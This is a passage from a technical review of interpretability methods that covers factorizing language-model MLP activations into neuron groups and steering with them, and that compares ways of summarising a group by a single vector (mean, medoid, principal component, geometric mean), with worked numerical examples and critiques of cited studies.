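In the layers tested, more than 75% of groups had a positive score. For 100 groups, the average in Llama ranged from 2.99 in layer 0 to 0.48 in layer 31, the last. If the logarithm is natural, these correspond to typical ratios of about 20 and 1.6. The score uses only the ratio, so it doesn't measure how strong the match is. For example, similarities of 0.03 and 0.01 give the same score as 0.6 and 0.2.

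Shafran and colleagues compared these groups with two kinds of sparse autoencoder. They sampled 100 features per layer from publicly available autoencoders trained on MLP outputs, and they trained their own autoencoders, with 100 features each, on the same 200 sentences. They plot the comparisons but give exact averages only for SNMF. In the plots for Llama and Gemma 2 2B, SNMF generally matches or exceeds the public autoencoders and does better than the ones they trained. Results for GPT-2 Small follow similar trends.

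This doesn't show that SNMF is generally better at finding concepts. The public autoencoders have to cover all kinds of text, while the SNMF groups cover 200 sentences on 20 topics. The descriptions also came from different sources, with those for the public autoencoders' features taken from Neuronpedia. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that SNMF's higher scores may partly reflect better descriptions, because *Y* shows directly which tokens belong to a group.

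The autoencoders trained on the same sentences avoid the first problem but were hard to train. Shafran and colleagues trained 252 of them and compared 2,520 saved versions. Weak pressure towards sparsity made the features too dense, and strong pressure left many features that never activated. The researchers think further tuning could make small autoencoders more competitive, but the result suggests that SNMF is easier to use on a small dataset.

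### Steering towards a concept

A group could respond reliably to a concept without influencing what the model writes about it. To test this, Shafran and colleagues gave Llama and Gemma the words "I think that" and amplified one group while the model continued the sentence. They adjusted the strength to reach seven levels of KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions move from their usual values, so that no method would look better merely because it changed the predictions more. They tried both the feature *f* and its negative, −*f*, since some features suppress a concept, and sampled eight continuations for each setting, giving 112 per feature. GPT-4o-mini judged how strongly the concept appeared and how fluent the text was, and the final score combines the two.

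#### The difference-in-means baseline

One of the baselines was difference-in-means, which subtracts one average from another. Given a set of tokens *T*₊ from sentences about a concept and a set *T*₋ from neutral sentences, the direction for the concept is

*d* = (1/|*T*₊|) Σ *h*(*t*) − (1/|*T*₋|) Σ *h*(*t*),

where *h*(*t*) is the MLP output at token *t*, the first sum runs over *T*₊ and the second over *T*₋. The subtraction is meant to remove whatever the two sets have in common, such as ordinary grammar. The method is supervised, since someone has to name the concept and supply the examples. Shafran and colleagues used 72 sentences of each kind.

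#### The steering results

SNMF steered better than both kinds of autoencoder in all the layers tested, and often matched or beat difference-in-means. Its average scores in Llama, for 100 groups, were 0.10 in layer 0, 0.27 in layer 8, 0.31 in layer 16, 0.45 in layer 23 and 0.31 in layer 31. The standard deviations were between 0.12 and 0.32, so some groups steered much better than others in the same layer. Layer 0 scored badly because changes made there pass through the whole model and often make its writing less fluent, even if the concept appears. The steering benchmark covers only Llama and Gemma, although the abstract also mentions GPT-2.

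Shafran and colleagues attribute the weaker results of difference-in-means to unrelated material in the sentences about the concept. Especially in early layers, the tokens in a sentence have little in common, so their average is less informative. This seems plausible, because if a sentence has 20 tokens and only one is "resonate", the other 19 make up 95% of its contribution to the mean, and subtracting the mean of 72 neutral sentences won't cancel them exactly. SNMF can give those tokens a strength of zero. But this is an argument against averaging whole sentences, and a mean over only the relevant tokens might have come closer to SNMF's results.

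The feature descriptions may also raise the scores. In the later layers, GPT-4o-mini described each feature using the tokens that its vector would make most and least likely. Adding the vector makes the tokens it promotes more likely almost by definition, so we should expect some success at steering towards the description. This applies to every method, so it doesn't by itself explain why SNMF did better. But it means that a high score in these layers doesn't show that a group steers towards the same concept that activates it.

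All of these scores depend on a language model as judge. Shafran and colleagues had people assess 50 of the judged examples, and their assessments had a rank correlation of 0.8 with GPT-4o-mini's. This is good evidence that the judge orders continuations much as people would, but it doesn't test whether the descriptions were accurate. Shafran and colleagues also note that the results may still depend on how the prompts are worded.

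### What the factorization leaves out

A hundred groups can't reproduce the activations of 14,336 neurons exactly, except by coincidence, because every sum of 100 columns lies in a space of at most 100 dimensions. This matters little in the steering experiment, which adds a group's vector to the model without replacing anything. It matters more if we treat the groups as a full account of the layer, since the part of the activations that *ZY* misses could contain further groups.

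Bağcı and colleagues report that semi-NMF reconstructs activations poorly in DINOv2. They used about eight times as many groups as neurons, but twice as many are enough for an exact reconstruction. We could give each neuron one group with a weight of 1 and another with a weight of −1, and let *Y* hold the sizes of its positive and negative activations. The poor reconstruction must therefore come from how the factorization was fitted. The exact solution would be useless as an explanation, though, because each group would contain only one neuron.

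Semi-NMF also did less well with the three judges from that experiment in another network, an image transformer trained on labelled photos. They preferred its units in only 47% of comparisons, and Bağcı and colleagues ranked it eighth of twelve methods for that network. But replacing the network's activations with semi-NMF's reconstruction reduced accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, although the reconstruction missed a third of the variation. Much of what a factorization leaves out may therefore be irrelevant to a particular task.

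Another practical drawback is that *Y* contains strengths only for the inputs in the table, so finding them for a new input requires another search with *Z* fixed. Shafran and colleagues avoid this search in their detection test by using cosine similarity, which compares each group with the input separately instead of fitting all the groups together. The cat group (1, 2, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with the car photo, although its strength there is 0.

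### Whether repeated runs find the same groups

Bağcı and colleagues call semi-NMF unstable, meaning that repeated runs on the same data give different results. Shafran and colleagues describe their method as robust to different starting values. Both descriptions can be correct because they refer to different measurements.

Shafran and colleagues compared random starting values with ones from k-means and from singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of finding the main directions in a table. The average detection scores in Llama were mostly similar with all three.

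| Starting values | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 | Layer 18 | Layer 25 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.99 | 1.67 | 0.81 | 2.35 | 1.89 | 0.48 |
| SVD | 2.76 | 1.63 | 0.94 | 2.26 | 2.07 | 0.47 |
| k-means | 2.55 | 1.69 | 0.79 | 2.45 | 1.58 | 0.85 |

Steering scores differed by at most 0.06 in any layer. K-means and SVD mainly improved speed, taking an average of 1,484 and 2,474 steps respectively, compared with 3,325 for random values.

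This shows that the groups are about equally good on average, but two runs with the same average score could contain different groups. To test for this, Bağcı and colleagues fitted semi-NMF to the same data from three random starts and paired the groups from different runs to make them as similar as possible. The average cosine similarity of the pairs was 77.3%.

Semi-NMF's result is far from the worst in the comparison. A basic sparse autoencoder scored 13.3% and a transcoder 65.1%, while the Archetypal autoencoder, designed for stability, scored 86.9%. DUNE scored 91.7%, but it has no random starting values, and its subunits could pair only with others from the same neuron, so its figure isn't directly comparable. Semi-NMF is better described as moderately stable in this test than as unstable.

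Some instability follows from allowing negative weights. The table for P, Q and R has other exact factorizations, including this one:

| Group | Weights for P, Q, R | Cat | Close-up of a cat | Car | Cat on a car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0, 2, −0.5) | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Second | (2, 0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The first group still appears only in photos with cats, but P is no longer in it. The second group now appears in every photo, including those with no car. Keeping only the largest weights wouldn't rule out this alternative, since both factorizations use two neurons per group. Requiring *Z* to be non-negative would rule it out, and for this table would leave only the original groups, though their order and scale could still vary. A preference for zeros in *Y* would also favour the original, which has three zeros there compared with one in the alternative.

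We can't apply the 77.3% figure directly to Shafran and colleagues' groups. Bağcı and colleagues used an image network and thousands of groups for 768 neurons, whereas Shafran and colleagues used a few hundred groups for many thousands of neurons. Having far more groups than neurons leaves much more freedom to divide the same activations in different ways. Someone using SNMF on a language model can repeat the pairing test on their own layer and look at each group separately, because an average of 77% could come from many groups that recur almost exactly and some that don't recur at all.

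### Choosing the number of groups

SNMF doesn't determine the number of groups, *k*. Shafran and colleagues found that detection scores generally improved as they raised *k* from 100 to 400, so more groups may give cleaner concepts. But the scores got worse in layer 12 of Gemma, where the researchers suggest that *k* may have exceeded the number of meaningful concepts.

They also argue that different values of *k* can reveal different levels of detail. Factorizing *Z* with a smaller *k* merges specific groups into broader ones, as when groups for single weekdays combine into a group for days. To test this more widely, they formed 500 groups from 873 sentences and then reduced these to 200. They linked each broad "parent" group to the specific "child" groups that contributed to it, and compared the words that parents and children made more likely. In Llama, 46% of the words most strongly promoted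 by the children were also among the parent's top 50, compared with 5% for randomly paired groups. In Gemma, the figures were 37% and 0%.

Shafran and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the hierarchy is a property of the model, not the method. The random pairs show that the links aren't arbitrary. But the second factorization approximates each child as a weighted sum of parents, so we would expect a child and its main parent to promote some of the same words even if the model had no hierarchy. A stricter test would compare these parents with groups formed directly from the activations at *k* = 200. If the same broad groups appeared, they would be less likely to be an artifact of repeated factorization.

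Shafran and colleagues didn't test their method with thousands of groups and leave open whether it would scale. The right number of groups, *k*, also depends on the text. Four hundred groups for 200 sentences can include a group for a single word, such as "resonate", but 400 groups for a large, varied collection would have to be much broader.

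## Computing one vector for a group

Factorization produces a vector for each group as it finds the groups. Clustering only lists each group's members, so researchers still have to combine them into one vector. The right way to do this depends on whether they want to compare two groups, measure how strongly an image contains what a group detects, or estimate how much the group influences a later neuron.

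Suppose a group has *n* members with vectors *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ. In NeurFlow, for example, each member is one behaviour of a neuron, and its vector is the layer's mean response to the patches that show that behaviour. The table lists the common ways to summarise a group. In it, *ûᵢ* is *vᵢ* divided by its length, *pᵢ* is the probability that member *i* belongs to the cluster, *d* is any measure of distance, and *xᵢ* is a non-negative number for member *i*, such as its activation.

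| Summary | Formula | What it keeps | Most influential members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | *m* = (1/*n*) Σ *vᵢ* | Average direction and size | Those with the longest vectors |
| Mean of normalised members | (1/*n*) Σ *ûᵢ* | Average direction | None because of length |
| Membership-weighted mean | Σ *pᵢvᵢ* / Σ *pᵢ* | Average of the typical members | Those the algorithm assigns most confidently |
| Sum | Σ *vᵢ* | Total size | Those with the longest vectors |
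| Geometric mean | (*x*₁ × … × *xₙ*)^(1/*n*) | Agreement | Those with the lowest values |
| Medoid | The *vⱼ* with the smallest Σ *d*(*vᵢ*, *vⱼ*) | One actual member | The most central one |
| First principal component | The *u* of length 1 with the largest Σ (*u* · (*vᵢ* − *m*))² | The main difference between members | Those furthest from the mean |

### Means and the length of each member

If a group's two members are (10, 0) and (0, 1), with lengths of 10 and 1, their mean is (5, 0.5). This mean is 5.7 degrees from the first member and 84.3 degrees from the second. Dividing each member by its length before averaging gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose mean, (0.5, 0.5), is 45 degrees from both. O'Mahony and colleagues divided by length after averaging, which would shorten (5, 0.5) to a length of 1 without changing its direction.

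Whether to normalise the vectors before averaging them depends on why some are longer. If one neuron's top patches have higher contrast and so activate the whole layer more, the extra length has little to do with the group, and it makes sense to remove it. But a vector may also be short because the layer barely responds to the patches, and normalising would give this weak and possibly noisy response as much influence as a strong one.

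Averaging in two stages involves another choice, which is how to weight the behaviours. Suppose a whisker neuron has a mean activation of 8 over the 40 patches in P's cat behaviour and 4 over the 10 patches in Q's. Averaging the two behaviours gives 6, whereas averaging all 50 patches gives 7.2. Cao and colleagues average the behaviours to compute a group's centre. This stops P from having four times as much influence as Q, but it also gives full weight to a behaviour that consists of a single outlier.

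The membership-weighted mean reduces the influence of doubtful members. In DUNE, which divides a neuron into subunits, the members of a cluster are contribution vectors *cᵢ* already scaled to length 1, and their representative is

*r* = Σ *pᵢcᵢ* / |Σ *pᵢcᵢ*|.

Suppose a cluster contains two copies of the vector (1, 0), each with probability 1, and the vector (0.6, 0.8) with probability 0.25. The plain mean points 17 degrees away from the first two vectors, while the mean weighted by these probabilities points 5 degrees away.

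This helps if the uncertain member is partly a mistake, but near-duplicates can make part of a cluster look dense and therefore typical. Bağcı and colleagues note that several positions from one image can appear among a neuron's strongest activations. In their main experiments, they kept only two randomly chosen positions per image. They did this mainly to limit the amount of data, but it also reduces near-duplication.

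There is no direct evidence that the weights improve DUNE's results. Bağcı and colleagues compared HDBSCAN, which supplies the probabilities, with k-means. HDBSCAN produced more coherent subunits and k-means did slightly better on the simulation score, but changing the algorithm changes the clusters as well as the weights. A cleaner test would keep the HDBSCAN clusters and set every probability to 1.

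### Using an actual member

The mean of a group can be unlike any of its members. *PCA-Based Interpretable Knowledge Representation and Analysis of Geometric Design Parameters* (2026) gives a geometric example in which the average of several helices is not a helix. A medoid avoids this because it is always one of the members. For a group of behaviours, we can show the medoid's patches, but there may be no photograph that produces the mean.

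A medoid is particularly useful when a fraction of a component makes no sense. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) treats each circuit as a set of model components, clusters similar circuits, and represents each cluster by its medoid. The distance between two circuits is 1 minus the fraction of their combined components that they share. Suppose the circuits are {A, B}, {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}. The distances from {A, B} to the other two total 1/3 + 1/3 ≈ 0.67, while the total for either of the others is 1/3 + 1/2 ≈ 0.83, so {A, B} is the medoid. The mean would also contain a third of C and a third of D.

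The medoid must be a member of the group, but its total distance from the members is still at most twice that of the best possible point, provided the distance satisfies the triangle inequality. However, using the medoid discards whatever the other members would have added, and a small change in the data can make a different member the medoid. In a group of two, both members are equally central, so the choice is arbitrary.

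*Robust Prototypical Networks for Few-Shot Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2026) compares the mean and the medoid directly, though outside interpretability. Its classifier represents each type of fault by one vector, obtained by combining several estimates. With one labelled example per fault and 10 estimates, accuracy was 93.0% for the mean and 91.0% for the medoid. With five examples, the figures were 93.9% and 93.6%. According to the paper, the mean did better because averaging reduced the estimates' random errors, and the estimates were so close together that there were no outliers to distort it. Averaging two estimates instead of using one raised accuracy from 73.5% to 89.1%.

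The neurons in a group aren't repeated estimates of one true vector. Two floppy-ear detectors may differ because they prefer different ears, in which case averaging them removes a real difference along with the noise. There is still reason to prefer the mean for a tight group, with the medoid to illustrate it.

Keeping a single member of each group can also give erratic results. *Building Envelope Inversion by Data-driven Interpretation of Ground Penetrating Radar* (2026) grouped correlated radar features and kept one from each group, typically the one closest to the centre. Accuracy was about 0.93 with three or four features, fell as more were added, and recovered at around 30.

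### Why the first principal component is different

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most. It normally subtracts the mean first, so its first component describes how a group's members differ rather than what they have in common. If a group consists of (2, 1) and (2, −1), the mean is (2, 0), but the first principal component is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the mean. The component's sign is arbitrary, since (0, −1) fits equally well.

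We can skip the subtraction and look for the *u* that maximises Σ (*u* · *vᵢ*)². For (2, 1) and (2, −1), this gives (1, 0), the same direction as the mean. But squaring gives long vectors even more influence than they have in a mean. For (10, 0) and (0, 1), the result is (1, 0), so the second member has no effect. The ordinary first component is therefore more useful alongside the mean, to show the main way a group varies, than as a replacement for it.

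Applying PCA to a whole layer doesn't reliably find groups either. Bağcı and colleagues tried this on the last layer of DINOv2, keeping a quarter as many components as neurons. The components scored lower than the original neurons on coherence (33.0 compared with 36.2) but higher on simulation (14.5 compared with 10.5).

### Sums, means and group size

The sum is *n* times the mean, so the two vectors point in the same direction and give the same cosine similarities between groups. The choice between them matters a lot when we compare the influence of groups with different numbers of neurons.

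| Group | Contribution of each neuron | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 neurons | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 20 neurons | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

The larger group has more influence if we sum over its neurons and less if we average over them. The sum better estimates the effect of removing the whole group, while the mean describes a typical neuron in it.

NeurFlow calculates the link between two groups in successive layers by adding up a weight for every pair of an earlier neuron and a later behaviour. Each weight is the earlier neuron's integrated-gradients score for the later behaviour, divided by the total absolute score of all the neurons selected for that later neuron, so the absolute values of those neurons' weights add up to 1.

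To verify that groups with a larger sum have more impact regardless of their size, Cao and colleagues compared the sum with the mean on 500 random groups of 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 neurons. For each target neuron, they measured how closely the sum and the mean of a group's weights correlated with the loss, which is the share of the target's top patches that stay the same after the group is removed. They averaged the correlations over 10 target neurons from different classes, in both GoogLeNet and ResNet50. They plot the results for 10 layers but don't give the correlations as numbers or say how much better the sum was.

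The design favours the sum, because removing 50 neurons will usually change more than removing one, and a sum tends to grow with the number of neurons while a mean doesn't. The sum could therefore predict the effect of removal better than the mean even if the individual weights contained little information. Comparing groups of equal size wouldn't help, because the sum and the mean would then rank them identically. A more informative test would check whether the sum predicts the effect of removal better than the number of neurons alone.

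Adding weights also assumes that neurons act independently. The car neuron in the first example adds A, B and C, subtracts 15 and applies ReLU. Its activation for the first car photo is 6, which integrated gradients with a baseline of zero divides into 2.3 for A, 2.0 for B and 1.7 for C. The scores for A and B add up to 4.3, but removing both lowers the activation by 6, because C alone doesn't exceed the threshold of 15. In a separate experiment by Cao and colleagues, the correlation between summed absolute scores and the effect of removal weakened as they removed more neurons, as we would expect if neurons interact.

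NeurFlow's formula also keeps the sign of each weight, so a neuron with a weight of 0.3 and another with −0.3 add up to zero, although removing either could change the target. The sum also grows with the number of behaviours in the later group, so a link can reach 10 when that group has ten behaviours but can't exceed 1 when it has one. Dividing by the number of later behaviours would make these links comparable without discarding the total influence of the earlier neurons.

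### NeurFlow's confidence score

To measure how confidently the network detects what a group represents in an individual image, Cao and colleagues use the geometric mean described earlier. For an input *v* and a group of *n* neurons, the score is

*M*(*v*) = exp[(1/*n*) Σ log |*aᵢ*(*v*) / max *aᵢ*|],

where max *aᵢ* is neuron *i*'s highest activation in the dataset. Averaging the logarithms and then taking the exponential is the same as multiplying the *n* fractions and taking the *n*th root.

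The cat group of P, which also responds to cars, and Q, which doesn't, shows why the type of mean matters.

| Input | P | Q | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean of P's and Q's responses is half as large for a car as for a cat. The geometric mean is nonzero only when both neurons respond, so P's response to the car has no effect on its own.

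Cao and colleagues apply the score to crops of an image and show the crops that score above a threshold, which indicates where the group detects its concept. They also use the score to investigate mistakes. Most photos that ResNet50 wrongly classified as bees had high scores for the groups that represent pink petals and green backgrounds.

The drawback of the geometric mean is that one inactiveneuron can sharply lower the whole group's score. If four neurons have normalised activations of 0.9, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.05, their arithmetic mean is 0.65 but their geometric mean is only 0.42. Without the last neuron, both means would be about 0.85. If the last activation were exactly 0, the geometric mean would be 0 no matter how active the others were.

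Cao and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and compute the score from only the five neurons closest to the group's centre. This excludes a neuron that doesn't belong, provided its behaviour vector is far from the others. But if a silent neuron is among the five, it can lower the score more than it would in the full group. One activation of 0.05 reduces the score to 0.48 when the other four neurons are at 0.85, but only to 0.71 when 15 other neurons are at 0.85.

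A veto makes sense when each member has different unrelated behaviours and only the shared one activates them all, as with A, B and C. It makes less sense for GoogLeNet's floppy-ear detectors, because they prefer different kinds of ears. A photo of a dog with long, floppy ears could fail to activate a short-ear detector and so get a low score.

Dividing by a neuron's maximum activation also causes a problem when the neuron is polysemantic. Suppose P's activation reaches 10 for cars but only 3 for cats. P's fraction for cats is then at most 0.3, so the group's score for a cat is at most √0.3 ≈ 0.55, even if Q is at its maximum. NeurFlow partly avoids this by taking the maximum over patches from a single class, but those patches can still show several behaviours. Dividing by P's highest activation for cats would solve the problem, and the earlier clustering has already identified the cat patches.

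A more lenient option is to use the share of members that are active. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) scores each prompt on clusters of sparse autoencoder features, either by the share of a cluster's features with activations above zero or by their mean activation. For the four neurons above, the share would be 1, because even 0.05 counts as active. For P and Q it would be 0.5 on a car, the same as the arithmetic mean. One inactive member lowers the share by only 1/*n*, but the share cannot reject inputs that activate only part of the group.

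### Replacing a cluster with one neuron

Another way to summarise several neurons is to replace them with a single neuron that performs their function. Kuniya and Ohkubo (2026), in *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks*, did this to make networks smaller. They measured classification accuracy after compression, not whether a merged neuron is easier to interpret. The study also compares several ways of computing a representative neuron and shows that averaging neurons' weights is different from averaging their activations.

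The networks had hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each neuron used a sigmoid activation function,

*σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*z*),

which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Kuniya and Ohkubo clustered the neurons with k-means, using either their weights and biases or their activations for 10,000 training images. They then replaced each cluster with one neuron.

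Kuniya and Ohkubo's simpler method averages the members' incoming weights and biases. Each neuron's influence on the average is proportional to the sum of the length of its incoming weight vector, the size of its bias, and the length of its outgoing weight vector. They chose this over giving every neuron equal influence because it worked better in preliminary experiments, for which they give no figures.

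The second method tries to reproduce the members' average activation. Suppose two neurons receive values of 4 and 0 before the sigmoid. Their activations are 0.98 and 0.50, which average 0.74. A neuron with their average weights and bias would receive 2 and have an activation of 0.88, which is too high. To get 0.74, the new neuron needs to receive about 1.05. Kuniya and Ohkubo calculate this target for many inputs by applying the inverse sigmoid to the average activation, then use least squares to find the weights and bias that best fit the targets. Their average gives more influence to neurons with larger outgoing weights.

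The second method uses a mean for what the cluster detects, but it sums the outgoing weights, which determine the cluster's effect on the next layer. If two neurons always have the same activation and send it to a later neuron with weights of 0.6 and 0.2, their replacement needs a weight of 0.8 to have the same effect, and using the mean of 0.4 would halve that effect.

In Kuniya and Ohkubo's experiments on MNIST, average accuracy was highest when they clustered neurons by weights and computed the replacements with least squares. The merging methods also did better than deleting the neurons with the smallest weights, especially when few neurons remained. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the weighted average worked well at moderate compression, while least squares was better at strong compression. Each accuracy is an average over ten separately trained networks, which were not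 trained further after the merge.

When Kuniya and Ohkubo replaced real images with random inputs, least squares still helped, but clustering by activations got much worse. They conclude that weights are more useful for deciding which neurons to merge and activations for computing the replacement.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the choice of average, because the first method also computes outgoing weights differently, multiplying their weighted average by the number of neurons in the cluster. In the example with weights of 0.6 and 0.2, if both incoming weight vectors have a length of 0.4 and the biases are zero, this gives 0.9 instead of the correct sum of 0.8. Some of the advantage of least squares could come from using the sum. It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond small sigmoid networks. The inverse step isn't possible with ReLU, which turns every negative value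 into zero, and Kuniya and Ohkubo say that such functions would need a different method.

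## What the average loses

A group vector replaces several vectors with one, so it can't preserve every difference between them. If the group vector is the mean, we can calculate exactly how much of the members' squared length is lost. We can't tell from that amount whether the loss matters, because the lost part could be random noise or, for example, everything that distinguishes Monday from Friday.

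### How much the mean keeps

Suppose a group has members *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ with mean *m*. Each member is the mean plus a deviation from it, *vᵢ* = *m* + (*vᵢ* − *m*), so its squared length is

|*vᵢ*|² = |*m*|² + 2*m* · (*vᵢ* − *m*) + |*vᵢ* − *m*|².

If we average this over all the members, the middle term disappears, because deviations from a mean always add up to zero. That leaves

(1/*n*) Σ |*vᵢ*|² = |*m*|² + (1/*n*) Σ |*vᵢ* − *m*|².

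The last term is the within-group spread, the mean squared distance of the members from their mean. The members' mean squared length is therefore the sum of the part the mean keeps and the part it loses. For the earlier group of (10, 0) and (0, 1), the mean squared length is 50.5. The mean, (5, 0.5), has a squared length of 25.25, so averaging loses half.

If all the members have length 1, the share that the mean keeps depends only on the size of the group and on *c*, the average cosine similarity between pairs of members. Squaring the mean gives *n* products of a member with itself, each equal to 1, and *n*(*n* − 1) products of two different members, which average *c*. Dividing by *n*² gives

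|*m*|² = (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*) / *n*.

For ten vectors with *c* = 0.3, this is (1 + 2.7)/10 = 0.37, so 63% of the squared length is in the spread.

| Average cosine between members | 2 members | 10 members | 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 37% | 31% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 91% | 90% |

As the group grows, the share approaches *c*, so adding more members of the same kind can't make the mean more representative of each one.

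Members always look more similar to their mean than to one another, which makes it easy to miss how much averaging has lost. For unit vectors that are all equally similar to their mean, that similarity equals the mean's length. In the group of ten, it is √0.37 ≈ 0.61, about twice the average similarity between two members, partly because each member contributes to the mean.

O'Mahony and colleagues and DUNE both rescale their means to length 1. This restores the length but not the differences between members. It also moves the vector further from the members, because the mean is the point with the smallest mean squared distance to them. For the group of ten, the mean squared distance rises from 0.63 to 0.78. Before rescaling, a mean of unit vectors with a length of 0.61 shows that the members differ. After rescaling, it looks the same as the mean of ten identical vectors, so it makes sense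 to record the length first.

The percentage also depends on where zero is. The mean of the vectors (11, 10) and (10, 11) keeps 99.8% of their average squared length. If we subtract a baseline of 10 from every entry, the vectors become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the mean keeps only 50%. The spread is 0.5 in both cases, but the baseline makes it look negligible.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, describe an extreme version of this problem. In the middle layers of the language models they studied, a few unusually large activations put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. Their sparse autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B reproduced 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. A group's mean could keep almost all of its members' squared length by matching them along one dominant direction, while losing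 much of what distinguishes them. Removing that direction before calculating the share of squared length kept would reveal the loss.

### Members that cancel

If a group's two members are (3, 1) and (−3, 1), their mean is (0, 1). Both members depend mainly on the first neuron, but their values for it cancel in the mean, which loses 90% of their squared length. Contribution vectors, weights and the MLP outputs of language models can cancel like this, unlike activations after ReLU, which are never negative.

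Delisle and Tan measured cancellation in real models. The sparse autoencoders they studied limit how many features can be active at once, but not how strongly they activate. Such an autoencoder can reproduce the dominant direction with one feature that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and whose components in other directions cancel. For example, (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87) add up to (1, 0). Removing either vector gives a squared error of 1, three-quarters of it in the second coordinate. The squared error is still 1 if we remove both, but it is then all in the first coordinate.

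To measure this, Delisle and Tan took a cluster of features unusually well aligned with the dominant direction and ignored the part of each feature's contribution that lay along it. They then calculated

*C* = (sum of the contributions' squared lengths) / (squared length of their sum),

adding up the top and the bottom separately over all tokens. *C* is 1 if the contributions are at right angles, less than 1 if they reinforce one another, and more than 1 if they cancel. It ranged from 1.93 in Gemma-2-9B to 456.6 in Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 0.89 to 0.99 for random sets of features of the same size. In Qwen, the sum therefore had only about 0.2% of the squared length that the contributions had separately. Averaging would hide them just as thoroughly.

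The cancelling parts still matter to the model. For the 50 most important features in Qwen, Delisle and Tan removed only the parts outside the dominant direction. Removing these parts from one feature at a time raised the model's prediction loss by a total of 5.07, but removing them from all 50 together raised it by 1.98. This is what we would expect if removing one feature's parts leaves another feature's parts uncancelled, though some of the difference could come from other interactions between features, since effects on the loss don't add up exactly.

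These clusters contain learned features chosen for their alignment with one direction, not neurons or behaviours that respond to the same thing, so they aren't typical neuron groups. The value for Qwen is also far from typical of language models, because a single direction accounts for 99.9% of the variance in Qwen. The experiment shows that severe cancellation can occur in a trained model's representations, but not how common it is among neurons that share a function.

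### Losses that the spread doesn't show

The mean can represent some members poorly even when the spread is small. Suppose 90% of a group's members are (1, 0) and 10% are (0, 1). The mean is (0.9, 0.1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the majority but only 0.11 with the minority. Yet the spread accounts for only 18% of the squared length, compared with 63% for the group of ten.

The spread becomes more misleading as the mixture becomes more unequal. In the GPT-2 neuron, texts for one behaviour outnumbered those for another by almost 50 to 1. If the two behaviours had perpendicular unit vectors, the mean over all the texts would have a cosine similarity of only 0.02 with the rarer behaviour, but the spread would be less than 4%. This is another reason to separate a neuron's behaviours before averaging.

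Average pooling can lose information before anyone calculates a spread. A 4 × 4 feature map with one cell at 16 and zeros elsewhere has a mean of 1, and so does a map with 1 in every cell. The neuron might have detected a wheel in one photo and responded faintly to the texture of the whole image in the other. After pooling, both photos have the same entry for this neuron, so it adds nothing to the spread between them. Later clustering can't use the difference, but the next layer can, because it receives the map before pooling. For example, a neuron there that responds only to values above 10 would respond to the wheel but not to the texture. Taking the maximum would distinguish these two maps, but not a map with one cell at 16 from a map with 16 in every cell.

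The mean also leaves out which neurons fire together. The table shows two pairs of neurons over four inputs.

| Pair | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always together | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Always alternating | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Both pairs have the same mean and the same spread, 0.5. The spread is the sum of the two neurons' variances, so it doesn't include their covariance, which is 0.25 for the first pair and −0.25 for the second. This is a serious omission for neuron groups because covariance measures whether neurons tend to activate together. The argument for treating A, B and C as a car group was that only a car activates all three, but a mean in which all three are moderately high could also come from inputs that each activate only one.

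### Thresholds after the average

The rest of the network may respond differently to the mean than to its members, even if the mean is close to them. Suppose two inputs have activation vectors (*x*₁, *x*₂) of (8, 0) and (0, 8). In the next layer, neuron E computes ReLU(*x*₁ − 5) and neuron F computes ReLU(*x*₂ − 5). One layer later, neuron G computes ReLU(3 − E − F).

| Activation vector | E | F | G |
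|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 8) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Mean: (4, 4) | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Each of the two inputs activates E or F, but their mean activates neither, because both of its entries are below the threshold of 5. Neuron G is inactive for both inputs but active for their mean. If we fed the mean into the network to find out what the group does, we would get the wrong answer in both layers.

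In a ReLU network, this can't happen when the same neurons in the later layers are active for every member. Each combination of active and inactive neurons in those layers corresponds to a region of activation space, which some researchers call a polytope. Within a region, the later layers only multiply by fixed weights and add constants. The regions are also convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it. If all the members are in one region, their mean is too, and the network's response to the mean is exactly the average of its responses to the members. In the example, the two inputs and their mean are in three different regions.

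Large networks have too many regions for us to expect all the members of a group to share one. But neighbouring regions usually differ by only one neuron switching on or off, so crossing a few boundaries often changes little. In informal experiments, researchers found more boundaries per unit of distance between the activation vectors of images from different classes than between those of images from the same class. The difference was small but became more robust in later layers. This gives some support to averaging within tight clusters, and suggests more caution when averaging across different kinds of input.

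### What the days of the week share

An example from Shafran and colleagues shows what the neurons in a group have in common and what averaging them would dilute. They factorized MLP activations and found, among other groups, one for each day of the week. For every group, they listed the neurons with the largest weights and counted how many of these each pair of groups shared.

The groups for all seven days shared a core of neurons. The Monday to Friday groups overlapped more with one another than with the weekend groups, and Saturday and Sunday shared extra neurons. Each day also had some neurons exclusive to it. Randomly chosen groups for other concepts shared few neurons with any of the days.

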